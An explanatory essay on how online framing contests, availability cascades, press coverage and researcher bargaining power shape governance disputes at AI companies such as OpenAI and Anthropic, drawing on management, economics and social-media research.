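# How arguments among engineers and investors online affect disputes over AI safety governance

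## Framing contests, the technologist public and how AI companies are governed

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have repeatedly clashed with their directors, staff, investors and regulators over safety. A governance dispute is a conflict over who controls an AI company or what rules bind it, and it ends in a decision that outsiders can observe, such as a dismissal or a court order. Engineers and investors argue online about these disputes before they are resolved, as they did in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

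Much of the argument is about what the dispute is about. Suppose a board blocks the release of a new model. One account is that the directors are doing the job the public needs them to do. Another is that a handful of people who have never built anything are wrecking a company that has. Whether people want the board to stay or go will depend on which account they accept.

When the side whose account wins online also wins the dispute, that is weak evidence that the online argument affected the outcome. The same side may also have the money, the contracts or the law behind it, so a campaign can look decisive even when bargaining power had already determined the result.

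### Frames and framing contests

A frame is an account of what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. In a framing contest, people compete to get others to act on their own frame. In *Framing Contests*, the management scholar Sarah Kaplan (2008) built a model of these contests from fieldwork at one communications equipment manufacturer, which she calls CommCorp, just after the telecommunications bubble burst. Over eight months of 2002, she held 80 formal interviews, sat in on 33 meetings and collected the documents on two projects.

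Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where she then taught, describes one of them. Hugh, a senior scientist in the research lab, wanted CommCorp to respond to the crash by investing heavily in fibre-optic lines to consumers. His colleagues doubted that fibre had a future and that demand would recover, and some doubted that the technology he had prototyped was the right one. He walked out of one session because he felt he could not counter the people trying to stop the project. Later he and an associate reframed the project in a way that gave opponents less to object to, and built a coalition behind it. CommCorp made a small investment in a single product line, but never started the major programme Hugh had asked for.

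Kaplan found that people in these contests tried to establish their own authority to speak and undermine that of their rivals. They also tried to realign frames, which means redescribing a proposal so that someone with a different starting view or different interests could support it. Hugh's late recovery came from realignment.

Arguments about AI companies often involve both realignment and fights over authority. One fight over authority is about whether a director with no engineering background may judge a model's dangers. The way Anthropic presents itself is an example of realignment. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", a goal that both a worried researcher and a hopeful investor can support.

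Kaplan argues that frames help to produce decisions as well as justify them afterwards. If frames only justified what powerful people had already decided, as a sceptic would claim, the online argument about AI companies would be mostly noise. She also argues that uncertainty lets people without much formal power gain some, and that nobody chooses a frame at will, because careers and positions shape what people are able to see. A chip investor and an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems do what their makers intend) may therefore both be sincere when they describe the same event differently.

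Kaplan concedes that her study has a narrow scope. The people she observed had the same employer and sat in the same meetings, whereas most people who post about OpenAI will never meet its directors. Her evidence makes it credible that a frame can change a decision in a firm under stress. Whether people outside the firm can use a frame to do the same is a separate question, and the answer depends on who they are and what the company needs from them.

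### The technologist public

The technologist public consists of the engineers, researchers, founders and investors who follow and discuss AI companies on X, on forums such as LessWrong and Hacker News, in newsletters and podcasts, and in open letters. It is small compared with the general public and unusually well informed. Two days after Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a 35-part close reading of the roughly 300-page document. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was written for readers who wanted to know who would be able to overrule whom.

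AI companies have reason to care what these people think because they depend on many of them. Some are employees who could take their skills to a rival. Others are graduates and senior researchers whom the companies hope to hire next year, and who read the same forums. Investors supply money, and engineers at other firms often choose which model their employer pays for. All of these people have leverage, meaning they can harm the interests of whoever makes the decision, though to very different degrees. Many other vocal participants have no leverage, and view counts don't show who has it.

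In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that a continuing fight with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its stance on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). These warnings are limited evidence of the actual risk, because companies list even unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits. But they do show that Anthropic and its lawyers thought lost sales from reputational harm were plausible enough to include.

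Two camps do much of the arguing, although many engineers belong to neither.

People in the safety-concerned camp believe advanced AI could escape human control or give catastrophic power to people who misuse it. They think companies racing one another will neglect safety, so somebody must be able to slow them down. Many came to this view through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and funded much early work on AI risk. Anthropic grew out of this camp. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that they did so primarily because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

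The safety camp has since split over Anthropic. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Amodei and the protesters agree that the technology could kill everyone, but disagree about whether a careful company at the front of the race reduces that danger or adds to it.

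Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible and that safety restrictions do more harm than good. They defend this on moral grounds, arguing that AI will cure diseases and make people richer, so delaying it harms real people, while extinction is a conjecture that nobody can test. They add that rules written in the name of safety tend to protect large companies from small ones, and that giving a government or committee the power to decide who may build AI is itself dangerous. In the best-known statement of this view, the Techno-Optimist Manifesto of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down will cost lives. Some accelerationists call themselves "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism, the movement they oppose.

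Andreessen also has a theory about why alarming ideas spread, and it applies just as well to his own side. In *Availability Cascades*, an undated post on his newsletter, he calls the concept in the title the most important idea he has come across in 20 years.

### How an account spreads

The concept of an availability cascade comes from *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It builds on the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. When many people voice a belief, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so still more people voice it. A striking event usually sets off this loop.

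People join a cascade for two reasons. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a question treat the visible beliefs of others as evidence. In a reputational cascade, people endorse what they take to be the dominant belief, whatever they privately think, because they want approval or fear censure. The two usually occur together and reinforce each other, and they look the same from outside. An anonymous poll would tell them apart, because people in a purely informational cascade believe what they are saying and would give the same answer in private.

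Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining an informational cascade is not irrational. A small example, in the style of models that economists published in 1992, shows why.

Suppose a board has dismissed its chief executive, and people decide one after another, in public, whether the board was right. Before any evidence, the odds are even. Each person has one piece of private evidence, a signal, that is correct two times in three. Anyone still undecided after weighing the evidence follows their own signal.

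The first person has only her own signal, so she follows it. Suppose she posts for the board. The second person can infer her signal from her post. If his signal agrees with hers, he also posts for the board. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and leave him undecided, and he follows his own and posts against the board. Two posts for the board therefore mean that both signals favored it. Each of those signals doubles the odds that the board was right, so the odds are now 4 to 1.

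The third person now receives a signal against the board, which halves the odds in the board's favour to 2 to 1. Since the odds still favour the board, the third person sensibly copies the first two. The fourth person learns nothing from that post, because the third would have written the same thing whichever signal had arrived. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone who follows. Even when a thousand people have agreed in public, their posts provide only as much evidence as the first two did.

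Those first two people are both wrong one time in nine (a third of a third) and both right four times in nine. The other four times, they disagree, their posts cancel out, and the process starts again with the next pair. One in five matching pairs is therefore wrong, so the whole crowd settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If 101 people had each voted on their own signal without seeing anyone else's vote, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

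An insider with strong evidence can resist the crowd's view. If the insider's evidence is right nine times in ten and points against the board, while the crowd's view implies odds of 4 to 1 in the board's favor, the combined odds are 9 to 4 against the board. If readers know that this person is an insider, the post may persuade some of them too. Kuran and Sunstein likewise allow that people with considerable private information may remain unswayed. This is one reason a statement from a company's own researcher can count for more than a thousand reposts.

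X does not meet the assumptions of the example. A ranking algorithm determines the order in which people see posts, and early posters often draw on the same source. Two posts based on the same rumour amount to one piece of evidence, so the crowd's agreement is even less reliable than the arithmetic implies.

A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares several resignation posts by researchers at AI companies, which gave much the same warning but reached audiences of very different sizes. He notes that having the largest audience does not show that an author was more credible than the others. An early post may spread further because of its timing or which accounts shared it first. Andreessen agrees at least that nobody can judge a topic's importance from the size or absence of a cascade. The fact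 that a warning went viral is therefore not a reason to dismiss it or to trust it.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start a cascade availability entrepreneurs. Their examples, from opposite ends of politics, are environmental groups that cite Love Canal, a notorious toxic-waste site, and corporations that cite outsized punitive damages when they want to limit lawsuits. Both camps in the AI argument have such people. Andreessen admits to being one and says his post is an attempt to start a cascade about the idea of cascades.

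Some cascades stay local, spreading through one subgroup without affecting anyone else. A view can become nearly unanimous among AI engineers on X without a single state legislator hearing of it, so Andreessen's view that social media has removed what was left of the barrier between local and global cascades seems too strong. But a local cascade may be enough to affect an AI company if it spreads among the company's own staff.

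As remedies, Kuran and Sunstein proposed better insulating civil servants from mass demands and giving the public an accessible database of scientific facts about risk. In *Fear of Democracy*, a critique of Sunstein's wider work on risk, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued that this sort of programme overlooks how risk regulation also endorses one contested cultural vision over another. Their objection fits the AI camps rather well. Better facts about what models can do might narrow the gap between an accelerationist and a safety researcher, but they would not settle the part of the dispute that is about who ought to hold power.

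### Who can decide what

An account changes a decision only if it reaches someone who can make that decision, however widely it spreads. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board, the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. At an AI company, running the business includes deciding what to train and when to release it. The leading AI companies have each changed this arrangement in different ways, so whom a campaign would need to persuade depends on the company's structure.

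Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. It has five classes of stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains who holds them.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
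|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own together | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
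| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 it had four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and one empty seat. Anthropic told public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. An online campaign that persuaded all of them would not decide a vote, though it might move the share price. Amazon and Google have no vote. Large investors like them can choose whether to put in more money and can do whatever their contracts allow.

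Staff have more influence than their limited vote alone gives them. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their single share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, staff opinion has some formal weight there, in addition to the threat to resign that employees have at any company. The founders' share lapses once the number of founders in their joint company, out of seven, has been below three for 90 days. On his reading, the trust will then be in charge.

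Governments can influence AI companies without owning shares or relying on employees to threaten to leave. They can pass laws, cancel contracts and, where a charity is involved, refuse to let it change its form. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so when it wanted to restructure it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* lists the terms that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced in October 2025. The nonprofit keeps control of the new public benefit corporation, whose directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. A safety committee that stays with the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.

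### What counts as prevailing

A side wins immediately if the person or body with the power to decide does what that side's frame called for, such as reinstating the chief executive or vetoing the bill. This result is easy to observe but can mislead, because a company may make a symbolic concession that appears to answer the criticism but leaves the disputed conduct much as it was. Checking about a year later whether the decision still stands and whether anyone behaves differently because of it can reveal this. Results can also be mixed, as when Hugh kept his project at CommCorp alive but lost most of what he had wanted from it. Kaplan also allows for contests that nobody wins, in which the frames never align and the firm postpones the decision indefinitely, which serves those who prefer the status quo as well as a win would.

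Critics of OpenAI's restructuring also distinguished the decision from what followed it. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, wrote that how OpenAI carried out the settlement's terms might matter more than the legal outcome, and named five indicators to track over the following year. Jennings had announced that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors, but according to the coalition, the nonprofit has sole power only to appoint them and shares the power to remove them.

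## What research shows about publicity, elite opinion and corporate decisions

Economists, sociologists and management scholars have tested whether publicity changes what companies do. None of the main studies is about AI companies, and most concern publicly traded firms. Some of the best evidence that press coverage can reverse a company's decision, even where the courts are ineffective, comes from Russia around 2000.

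### When a manager yields

Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, start from a condition that they adapt from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime. A manager is considering a move that would benefit her at other people's expense. She will hold back only if

expected benefit < Σ (pᵢ × RCᵢ) + (π × P)

Each *i* is a group whose good opinion matters to her, such as lenders. RCᵢ is what losing that group's good opinion would cost her, and pᵢ is the chance that the group hears of the move and believes the report. Σ adds these costs across all the groups. The last term is the chance of legal punishment, π, times its size, P.

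In a hypothetical case, a Russian manager expects to gain $10 million by issuing cheap shares to himself. If foreign investors found out, their distrust would raise his financing costs by $20 million. Disapproval from local business circles would cost him $2 million, and a fine would cost him $20 million. The choice of newspaper therefore matters, because a story read only by local business circles would not outweigh his gain unless it led to a fine.

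| | Foreign investors | Local business circles | Fine | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coverage | 10% chance: $2m | 50% chance: $1m | 5% chance: $1m | $4m |
| Campaign in the Russian press | 10%: $2m | 100%: $2m | 5%: $1m | $5m |
| Report in the *Wall Street Journal* | 60%: $12m | 50%: $1m | 10%: $2m | $15m |

He goes ahead with the plan if there is no coverage. He also goes ahead if every businessman in Moscow is talking about it, because he cares so little about their opinion. With the American report, he would lose more from the plan than he would gain.

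Publicity can also increase the harm to a decision-maker's reputation (RCᵢ) through the tone of the coverage. When the press revealed how much the New York Stock Exchange paid its chairman, Richard Grasso, even the most pro-business newspapers condemned it, and many of the directors who had approved his pay changed their position. The harm from a given fact can therefore depend on how the press frames it.

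Managers have to guess how much harm publicity will do before they make a decision, and may reverse it if they turn out to have guessed too low. If they foresee the outcry, they never make the decision, and researchers can't observe that publicity deterred them. Reversals are therefore easiest to find where managers underestimate the press, as Russian managers who had grown up with Soviet newspapers did.

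### Shaming Russian companies

The Hermitage Fund, chaired by Bill Browder, held on to its shares in Russian companies. After the 1998 financial crisis, it began to investigate how insiders were cheating other shareholders and to give its findings to Western reporters. Browder described the aim as "to frame the issue so that it is clear to everyone". He would give a journalist a small piece of a story and mention that a competitor would get it in three days. Hermitage also filed 32 lawsuits and lost 31, but Browder estimated that newspapers printed about 50 times as many words when a case began as when a court threw it out.

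Dyck and his co-authors tested whether any of this worked. They used a weekly bulletin by the Moscow investment bank Troika Dialog to list 98 serious cases, mostly from 1999 to 2002, in which insiders threatened the rights of outside shareholders. They then read the press for the following year. The company reversed the decision or made another significant change in 11 cases, shareholders got partial redress in 17, and the insiders got their way in the other 70.

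The *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* had covered 17 of the 98 cases. Shareholders won at least some redress in 59% of those, compared with 22% of the rest. One more article raised the chance of full redress by about five percentage points, after allowing for the company's size, its foreign ownership and the severity of the abuse.

That link might not be causal, since an outrageous theft both attracts reporters and provokes resistance. To isolate the effect of coverage, the economists used an instrument, something that changes the amount of coverage but has no other connection with the outcome. They chose Hermitage's portfolio at the end of 1998, before most of the abuses and before its press campaigns. Hermitage lobbied the press only where it had money at stake, and companies in which it held larger stakes later received more coverage. When the economists counted only the coverage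 predicted by those holdings, it still made redress more likely.

The method doesn't fully separate the effect of press coverage from that of Hermitage's other tactics. At the gas company Gazprom, for instance, Hermitage persuaded other investors to sign over enough votes to demand an independent audit. If that kind of pressure changed outcomes directly, the calculation overstates the effect of press coverage. Hermitage's record in court does suggest that the law had little effect.

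Coverage in Russian newspapers had no detectable effect. This was true even of *Vedomosti*, which the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* published jointly and which was about as credible as they were, but reached only readers of Russian. Dyck and colleagues concluded that a paper's audience mattered more than its credibility. Russian companies wanted foreign capital, and some of their owners also wanted invitations to Davos.

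They also sorted the 28 successes by what led to each one. A regulator stepped in in about 36% of them and a politician in 14%. In 29%, coverage strengthened opponents who were already fighting the company, and in the remaining 21% the company seems to have backed down by itself. One of Browder's stories shows how publicity could lead a regulator to act. He said the head of the securities commission asked him several times to raise particular points in the press, because the commission could respond to a scandal but could not be seen to start one. If Browder is right, publicity gave the regulator a public reason to do what he already wanted to do.

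The economists warn against applying their estimates to other countries, because Russia had just defaulted, its companies were desperate to return to foreign markets, and few knew how to run their own press campaigns. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, a post about the version of the paper that the *Journal of Finance* accepted, Zingales adds that coverage works only against conduct that violates widely accepted norms.

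That condition is a problem for AI safety campaigners. Nearly everyone agrees that executives shouldn't steal from shareholders, but accelerationists and safety researchers disagree about how fast a company should release its models. An accusation of haste may therefore not harm the company's reputation among accelerationists. Both camps would object to executives lying to their staff, so campaigners have good reason to look for charges of that kind.

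### Concessions that change little

American companies also respond to embarrassment. *BusinessWeek* used to publish lists of the country's worst boards of directors. Of the 50 companies on the 1996, 1997 and 2000 lists, 34 took observable steps to improve their governance, according to Roush (2007), in *Business journalism forces boards to change*. Joe, Louis and Robinson (2009), in *Managers' and Investors' Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness*, concluded that exposure forced companies to act and made shareholders richer. Individual investors reacted badly to the lists, but investment firms behaved as though they expected the companies to fix the problems.

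The figure of 34 out of 50 is hard to interpret unless we know how many similar companies reformed without appearing on a list. A board that a national magazine ranks among the worst in the country has probably already annoyed its shareholders, and might have reformed anyway.

An observable change at a company may also do little to restrain its managers. Bednar (2012), in *Watchdog or lapdog?*, showed that journalists cover companies more favourably when they make largely symbolic changes to board independence, even though these changes protect managers in practice. A new director can meet the formal test of independence and still owe the seat to the chief executive. Bednar also examined how favourable coverage may affect a chief executive's job security and pay, and who sits on the board. Managers may therefore benefit personally from reforms that don't restrain them.

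The yielding condition explains why a symbolic concession is attractive. After the American report, the invented Russian manager faces $15 million in expected costs against a gain of $10 million. Suppose he can appoint a respectable new director for half a million dollars, and that this cuts the cost of foreign investors' distrust from $20 million to $10 million. His expected costs fall to $9 million, or $9.5 million with the director's fee. That is less than his gain, so he can keep his cheap shares.

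An AI company could do much the same by setting up a safety committee that executives appoint and that can only give advice. Such a committee might still do some good. The way to find out is to see who prevails when the committee and the executives disagree.

Some companies respond to consumer boycotts with concessions, and others with public statements about their values. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) reviews earlier research showing that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. King's own previous work found that concessions were more likely when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and more likely still if the company's reputation had recently declined. In 2001, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist, and announced plans to raise its spending with minority businesses by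 35%. In 1990, a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered indecent. After two months, Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

### Blame, volume and share prices

Investors seem to care more about whom the press blames than about how much it writes. Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen (2018), in *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?*, studied 345 acts of corporate misconduct in Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium between 1995 and 2005. They coded the newspaper articles from the day each story broke and compared the company's share price with the price predicted from the market's movements. Over the five days around the news, the price fell by an average of 1.41%.

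The number of words in the articles made no difference to prices. Prices fell further when the reports blamed the corporation as a whole, but not significantly further when they blamed particular executives or employees. A company can dismiss a few individuals, but investors think problems across the whole organisation are harder to fix. They were more forgiving if they thought somebody could fix them, and once independent directors made up about 41% of the board, blaming the corporation no longer had a statistically significant effect. Prices also fell further when the press reported a formal investigation or gave a figure for the damage.

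Carberry and colleagues looked only at large newspapers and only at the first day, so they could have missed a story that grew over several weeks, as stories on X often do. They also measured share prices, which can fall without the company changing its conduct.

The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule analysed 342 protests that the *New York Times* had covered, all against listed companies. BYU News reported in *BYU study* that the average protest lowered the target's share price by between 0.4% and 1%, and that each paragraph of coverage was associated with a further drop of 0.1%. The size of the crowd, the number of organisations behind the protest and an accompanying boycott had no effect.

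The two results can probably both be right. King's explanation is that investors learn something new about a company from a protest. If so, a longer article informs more investors and gives them more detail. An official fraud investigation is big news however briefly a paper reports it. King and Soule also found that protests did more damage to companies that the press normally ignored. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the news every day, so investors learn very little from another protest outside their offices. They would learn more from an employee's detailed account of something the company had hidden.

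### Quiet and noisy politics

Publicity can also affect a company through the government. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business gets its way most easily on issues that few voters follow. His main cases were the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. On a technical subject like that, managers know more than legislators, and a politician who defies them earns no votes. Once voters start to care, as they often do about executive pay, politicians can gain votes by defying business, and managers' expertise counts for less.

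Dyck and his co-authors describe the same mechanism. They say entertaining news overcomes voters' "rational apathy", their sensible unwillingness to study matters they can't affect. They argue that the scandal over Grasso's pay weakened the New York Stock Exchange's lobbying to keep its monopoly.

Culpepper's theory concerns voters, and the technologist public is a tiny share of them. An AI bill can fill engineers' feeds for months and still be quiet politics in his sense, because company lobbyists are explaining the technical details to legislators whose constituents have never heard of it. In his theory, the online argument starts to matter when it reaches newspapers and voters. Even then, business may only change its approach. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that as political backlash against AI has grown, companies that used to resist regulation have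 tried to shape it in their favour.

### Companies without ordinary shareholders

A protest can't lower the share price of a company whose shares don't trade, but investors may still punish the company when it next needs money. Dyck and his co-authors expect a bad reputation to hurt a company most when it has to raise large sums soon, and AI companies that spend billions on computing are often in that position. But a private company's main investors can telephone the chief executive, so publicity adds little to what they know unless they learn from it how other people, such as staff or customers, are going to react.

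At Anthropic, public shareholders cannot remove the founders, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. A falling share price can still hurt the founders, because they own shares and pay their staff partly in shares. They may also value control, or their own idea of the company's mission, more than any share price. If so, the left-hand side of the yielding condition is very large.

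Directors of a nonprofit may own no shares, so public criticism would affect them personally through their standing among people whose respect they want. Dyck and his co-authors think managers will sometimes give way just to avoid looking like "the bad guys". But the anger of venture capitalists may matter little to a director who comes from the safety community, and may even be a mark of honour. That anger is a more direct threat to the organisation, which needs staff and money whatever its directors think of the people who supply them.

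Publicity can also work through regulators in disputes over AI governance. State attorneys general supervise charities, and they too may welcome a public outcry that helps them justify acting. But AI executives are less inexperienced with publicity than the Russian managers were. They argue on X themselves and employ professionals to help, and the economists expected a campaign like Hermitage's to achieve less against an opponent that ran its own.

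### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

Employees can hurt an AI company no matter who owns it. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI researchers had won concessions from their employers because they shared a strong culture and were in short supply. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, telling researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company did. Belfield's main examples come from 2013 to 2019 and include the staff protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

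He borrows a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Researchers had strong bargaining power by this definition because companies could not easily replace them or carry on with only a few staff, and a researcher who resigned could soon find another well-paid job. They were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left an employer over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But hardly any researchers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they had left.

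Belfield doubted that this would last. Universities were training more researchers, and companies might need fewer of the most skilled ones as they moved from research to deploying AI. Newcomers who hadn't spent years at the same small conferences might not stick together. By 2025 he seemed to have been partly right. Reis (2025) noted in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that resistance among AI workers appeared to have lessened.

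Curi describes a different situation in the autumn of 2026, when a small group of elite researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, criticised company strategy in public and often prevailed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had attacked. The company also endorsed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped make it friendlier to regulation. However, OpenAI's spokesperson attributed its policy positions to how fast its technology was advancing, and the political backlash was also pushing the company to support regulation, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the researchers.

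AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which affects the scarcity that Belfield wrote about. In a hypothetical laboratory where 1,000 researchers contribute equally, 100 resignations would reduce output by 10%. If AI agents did half the work and continued after the resignations, the loss would be only 5%. But if 50 people directed all the agents and 25 of them were among those who left, half of the agents' work would also stop, at least for a while, and the laboratory would lose 30% of its output.

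On these assumptions, automation takes bargaining power from most researchers and gives more of it to the few who direct the AI agents. Who the first twenty signatories of a petition are would then matter more than whether it has a thousand signatures. Even those few researchers would lose that power if the agents learned to direct one another. Belfield's argument therefore probably still holds for a small elite but is weakening for everyone else.

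Researchers would keep one source of influence no matter how well AI did their jobs. They know what happens inside the company, and outsiders believe them when they describe it. Companies can try to restrict this influence too. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needed to keep its systems safe.

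## How online arguments about AI are studied, and what the studies have found

Researchers need a record of who argued what, and when, before they can judge whether an online argument changed a decision. Such records exist for several arguments about AI, including the one over Altman's dismissal. They are fairly good evidence of how people framed the issues, but much weaker evidence of what influenced the decision-makers.

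### Collecting the posts

The period a study should cover depends on its question. Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, collected posts on X from 16 November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, to 7 January 2024. He returned on 22 November, so 46 of the 53 days they covered came after the dispute had ended. The later posts were still useful to them because they were studying how the industry imagines AI. A study of what influenced the board would need to exclude posts made after the directors made up their minds, which may have been some time before they announced their decision.

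Researchers can then choose a sample with two searches. Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, studied posts about the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. They recommend first searching for a narrow phrase, such as "Elon Musk AI letter", to find the people who took part, and then searching only those people's posts for a broader term, such as "ChatGPT". This keeps the sample manageable but misses anyone who followed the argument without using the narrow phrase.

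Collecting posts has become harder since Jess and Bayhan used X's free data service for academics, which no longer exists. Stanusch and Rogers opened new accounts on X and LinkedIn and saved what the sites showed them. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per query, according to *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions. The study combined the highest-scoring posts with the newest ones. Samples of high-scoring posts overstate how much people agreed because they leave out unpopular replies.

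### Coding a post

Coders then label each post with the frame it uses, following a codebook that defines every frame. Some codebooks use general frames, which let researchers compare different subjects. For example, *Understanding Divergent Framing of the Supreme Court Controversies* (2023) borrowed 14 frames, such as "morality and ethics", from *Modeling Framing in Immigration Discourse on Social Media* (2021) and applied them to 41,143 Reddit comments and 4,784 news headlines. A governance dispute calls for narrower frames, which record whom the poster blames and what the poster wants done.

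Suppose a company's board has blocked the release of a new model, and these three invented posts appear.

| Post | Problem | Cause | Remedy | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four people who never shipped anything just wrecked the best lab in the world. Reverse this tonight." | Damage to a good company | The directors | Lift the block | Unqualified board |
| "A board that can't say no isn't a board. Finish the tests, then ship." | An untested model | Hasty executives (implied) | Keep the block until the tests are done | Board doing its job |
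| "Funny how the safety people always end up in charge." | A grab for power (implied) | Safety advocates | None | Unclear |

The third post is the hardest to code. A coder who spends a lot of time on X will probably read it as an attack on the board, while another might find no frame in it.

For this reason two people usually code the same posts separately and check how often they agree. Raw agreement can flatter them. Say that each of two coders marks 80 posts out of 100 as attacks on the board, and that they agree about 84 posts. If they had marked 80 posts each at random, they would still have agreed about 68 on average. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts that chance agreement:

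κ = (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5

They are only halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so they should probably write a clearer rule for sarcasm and start again.

Some researchers object to measuring agreement between coders. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, had one person code 57 interviews with AI professionals, and they caution against forcing a statistical standard onto interpretive work. That seems reasonable for a long conversation whose meaning the interviewer has to work out, but less so for a claim such as "70% of posts attacked the board", which is unreliable if a second coder would have counted 50%.

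Software can classify far more posts than people can, but it is less accurate on the informal writing common online. In *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates*, Irani, Park and colleagues (2025) used an argument detector on congressional hearings and Reddit threads. It was right 89% of the time on formally structured arguments and 76% on informal ones.

### Putting posts in order and mapping who repeats whom

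Once researchers have coded the posts, they can compare them with dated events. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, using 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They fitted a line to the frequency of each topic, allowing the line to bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases. They then repeated this on 100 resampled versions of the data and kept the bends that appeared in at least half. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

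If a trend changes on the date of an event, that doesn't prove the event caused the change, and Dai and colleagues say that stronger causal claims would need further checks. Causes are even harder to separate in a boardroom dispute, where a resignation, a job offer and a viral post may all come on the same afternoon. Researchers then need to know the hour of each post and decision.

A repost map also shows how posts travel, with each account as a point and each repost as a line between two accounts. In *Online reactions to the 2017 'Unite the Right' rally in Charlottesville*, Tien, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) scored Twitter accounts as left or right by the media they followed. On a scale where 0 means people repost without regard to side and 1 means they repost only their own side, the network scored 0.8. If the two sides were equally active, about nine reposts in ten would stay within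 one side.

In a dispute at an AI company, such a map could show whether a frame that began among investors reached the company's staff before the board decided. But Jess and Bayhan left out quote posts, in which someone reposts a message with an added comment, because the comment often changes the meaning. Much of a framing contest happens in those comments. For example, an accelerationist might quote a safety researcher to mock her, spreading her words while attacking her frame.

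### What the studies have found

Few studies examine posts from a governance dispute itself, and the most relevant is by Stanusch and Rogers. They mapped the posts about Altman into networks and read samples closely, including the 50 LinkedIn posts that drew the most engagement. Three shared views of AI dominated: longtermism, which puts the far future first; ambivalence about regulation; and "techno-hagiography", the reverent treatment of technology and its leaders. They argue that the industry deflects criticism by changing the subject to the future, or absorbs it by admitting a problem and presenting itself as best placed to solve it. They did not set out to test whether any of this helped bring Altman back.

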